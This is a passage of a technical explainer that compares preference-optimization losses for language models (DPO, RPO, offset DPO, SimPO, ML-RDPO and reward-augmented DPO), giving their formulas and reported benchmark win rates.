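- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with the reward *R*. For a 9 and an 8 with a request for a 9, the 8 should then win 27 percent of the time. In the relabelled data, it never does.
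- The data contain enough information about good responses to requests for the top score. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model can extrapolate to a 10 from lower scores alone.
- Training includes an extra loss that keeps the model close to the chosen responses. The experiments used DPO without this term.

The bound also includes the factor (1 + e<sup>B</sup>)², where *B* is the range of *R*. With scores from 1 to 10, *R* runs from −81 to 0, which makes this factor larger than 10<sup>70</sup>. Shrinking *R* would reduce the factor but also make the assumed preferences more random. The theorem shows that the method works in principle, but it can't explain a 10-point gain from about 60,000 prompts.

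### Putting the score gap in the loss

NVIDIA's solution to unlearning was to change the loss instead of the prompt. Its reward-aware preference optimization, or RPO, gives each pair a target for *u* based on the difference between the two scores:

$$L_{\text{RPO}} = D\left[u \,\|\, v\right], \qquad v = \eta\,(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here η sets the scale of the scores, and *D* measures how much the preference implied by *u* differs from the one implied by *v*:

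$$D[u \,\|\, v] = \sigma(v)\log\frac{\sigma(v)}{\sigma(u)} + (1-\sigma(v))\log\frac{1-\sigma(v)}{1-\sigma(u)}$$

The distance is 0 when *u* equals *v* and grows if *u* goes past *v*. With η = 1, training on two responses scored 9 and 8 stops at *u* = 1, where the model's implied preference for the response scored 9 is 73 percent.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, instead subtract an offset that increases with the score difference:

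$$L_{\text{offset}} = -\log \sigma(u - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha f(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The function *f* is increasing, and α = 0 gives plain DPO. This is the same idea as the margin in Llama 2's reward model, applied to the language model itself. SimPO, another variant of DPO, subtracts a constant margin from every pair. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) presents both methods as cases of one formula.

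These are the losses for two pairs, using the raw score difference as the offset:

| *u* | DPO, either pair | Offset, 9 and 8 | Offset, 9 and 2 | RPO, 9 and 8 | RPO, 9 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 7.00 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 6.00 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 4.02 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

An offset makes the model separate a response scored 9 from one scored 2 more strongly than from one scored 8, but the loss on both pairs keeps falling as *u* grows. The offset therefore doesn't prevent unlearning, whereas RPO does.

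RPO and offset losses use only the difference between two scores, so they treat a pair scored 1 and 0 the same as a pair scored 10 and 9, even though the chosen response in the first pair is bad. Reward-augmented DPO can distinguish these pairs because the scores themselves are in the prompt. Prompt offsets don't affect RPO or offset losses, however, because they cancel out of the score difference.

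### Do score gaps improve on DPO?

Amini and colleagues compared the offset loss with DPO for making movie reviews more positive and text less toxic. Among the models with the best trade-offs between a high score and little drift from the original model, 57 to 100 percent were trained with the offset loss, depending on the task and the amount of data.

NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model with DPO and then with three rounds of RPO, using scores from its own reward model. The share of IFEval prompts on which the model followed every instruction rose from 61.7 to 79.9 percent during the RPO rounds, and its MT-Bench score rose from 7.90 to 8.22. But RPO used more examples than DPO, 300,000 compared with 160,000, so the RPO loss may not be the reason for the gains.

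*Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, a later NVIDIA study by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), is a better test. It shows that DPO is RPO with an infinite target for every pair. The researchers trained Llama 3 models with both methods on the same data and treated the scores of NVIDIA's reward model as the truth. The win rates are against the model before preference training.

| Method | 8B model, ordinary chat prompts | 8B model, AlpacaEval prompts | 70B model, ordinary chat prompts | 70B model, AlpacaEval prompts |
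|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| SimPO | 71.6% | 72.0% | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| RPO | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the three perform similarly when well tuned. RPO had no clear advantage even though the scores were correct by definition, so unlearning may do less harm than its critics think. But each pair consisted of the best response and a random one, so near-ties may have been less common than in other datasets.

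Training the model on new responses as it wrote them made a larger difference, raising the 8B model's win rate with RPO on ordinary chat prompts to 78.6 percent. This worked only with the true scores. When Sun and colleagues instead used scores from a reward model trained on the preference pairs, the win rate was 57.3 percent. The reward model's scores kept rising while the true scores fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

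Zhang and colleagues ran RPO themselves as a baseline for their own method.

| Length-controlled win rate | DPO | RPO | Reward-augmented DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 21.5% | 20.3% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.7% | 43.1% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM scores | 41.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |

RPO did worse than plain DPO on all three models, and Gemma ended 6 points lower than it started. Since Sun and colleagues found RPO and DPO about equal, Zhang and colleagues may not have tuned RPO well. The scale η matters in particular because GPT-4's scores run from 1 to 10, while NVIDIA developed RPO with its own reward model, whose scores have a different range.

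Zhang and colleagues also modified the DPO baseline for Qwen and Gemma with label smoothing, treating each preference as having a 30 percent chance of being wrong. In Sun and colleagues' framework, this is RPO with the same target for every pair, here *u* = log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. This target limited DPO only loosely for these two models, because with β = 0.01, *u* reaches 0.85 only when the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has changed by a factor of e<sup>85</sup>.

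Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, compare two further ways to use score gaps. RDPO has the same form as the offset loss, with the offset proportional to the difference in ratings. ML-RDPO adds a second term to the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{ML-RDPO}} = -\log \sigma(u) + \frac{(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - u)^2}{2V}$$

The developer sets *V* lower when the ratings are more trustworthy. For the responses scored 9 and 8, with *V* = 1, the loss is lowest at *u* = 1.23, so ML-RDPO limits unlearning much as RPO does. The two loss terms can also use different data, such as comparisons for some prompts and ratings for others.

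Viano and colleagues prove that accurate rating gaps let a model learn from far fewer examples. Known guarantees for methods that use only rankings worsen exponentially as the range of rewards grows. Their guarantees avoid this, even when the ratings are somewhat noisy. In their experiments on three models with seven or eight billion parameters each, RDPO had the highest average win rate on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, followed by ML-RDPO, and both beat DPO, SimPO and RPO.

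RDPO did best even though its loss, unlike those of ML-RDPO and RPO, has no point at which training on a near-tie stops. Score gaps may therefore help more by emphasising clear differences than by protecting good rejected responses. Neither Viano and colleagues' main comparison nor Sun and colleagues' study includes reward-augmented DPO, so the only evidence that a score works better in the prompt than in the loss comes from Zhang and colleagues' own baselines.
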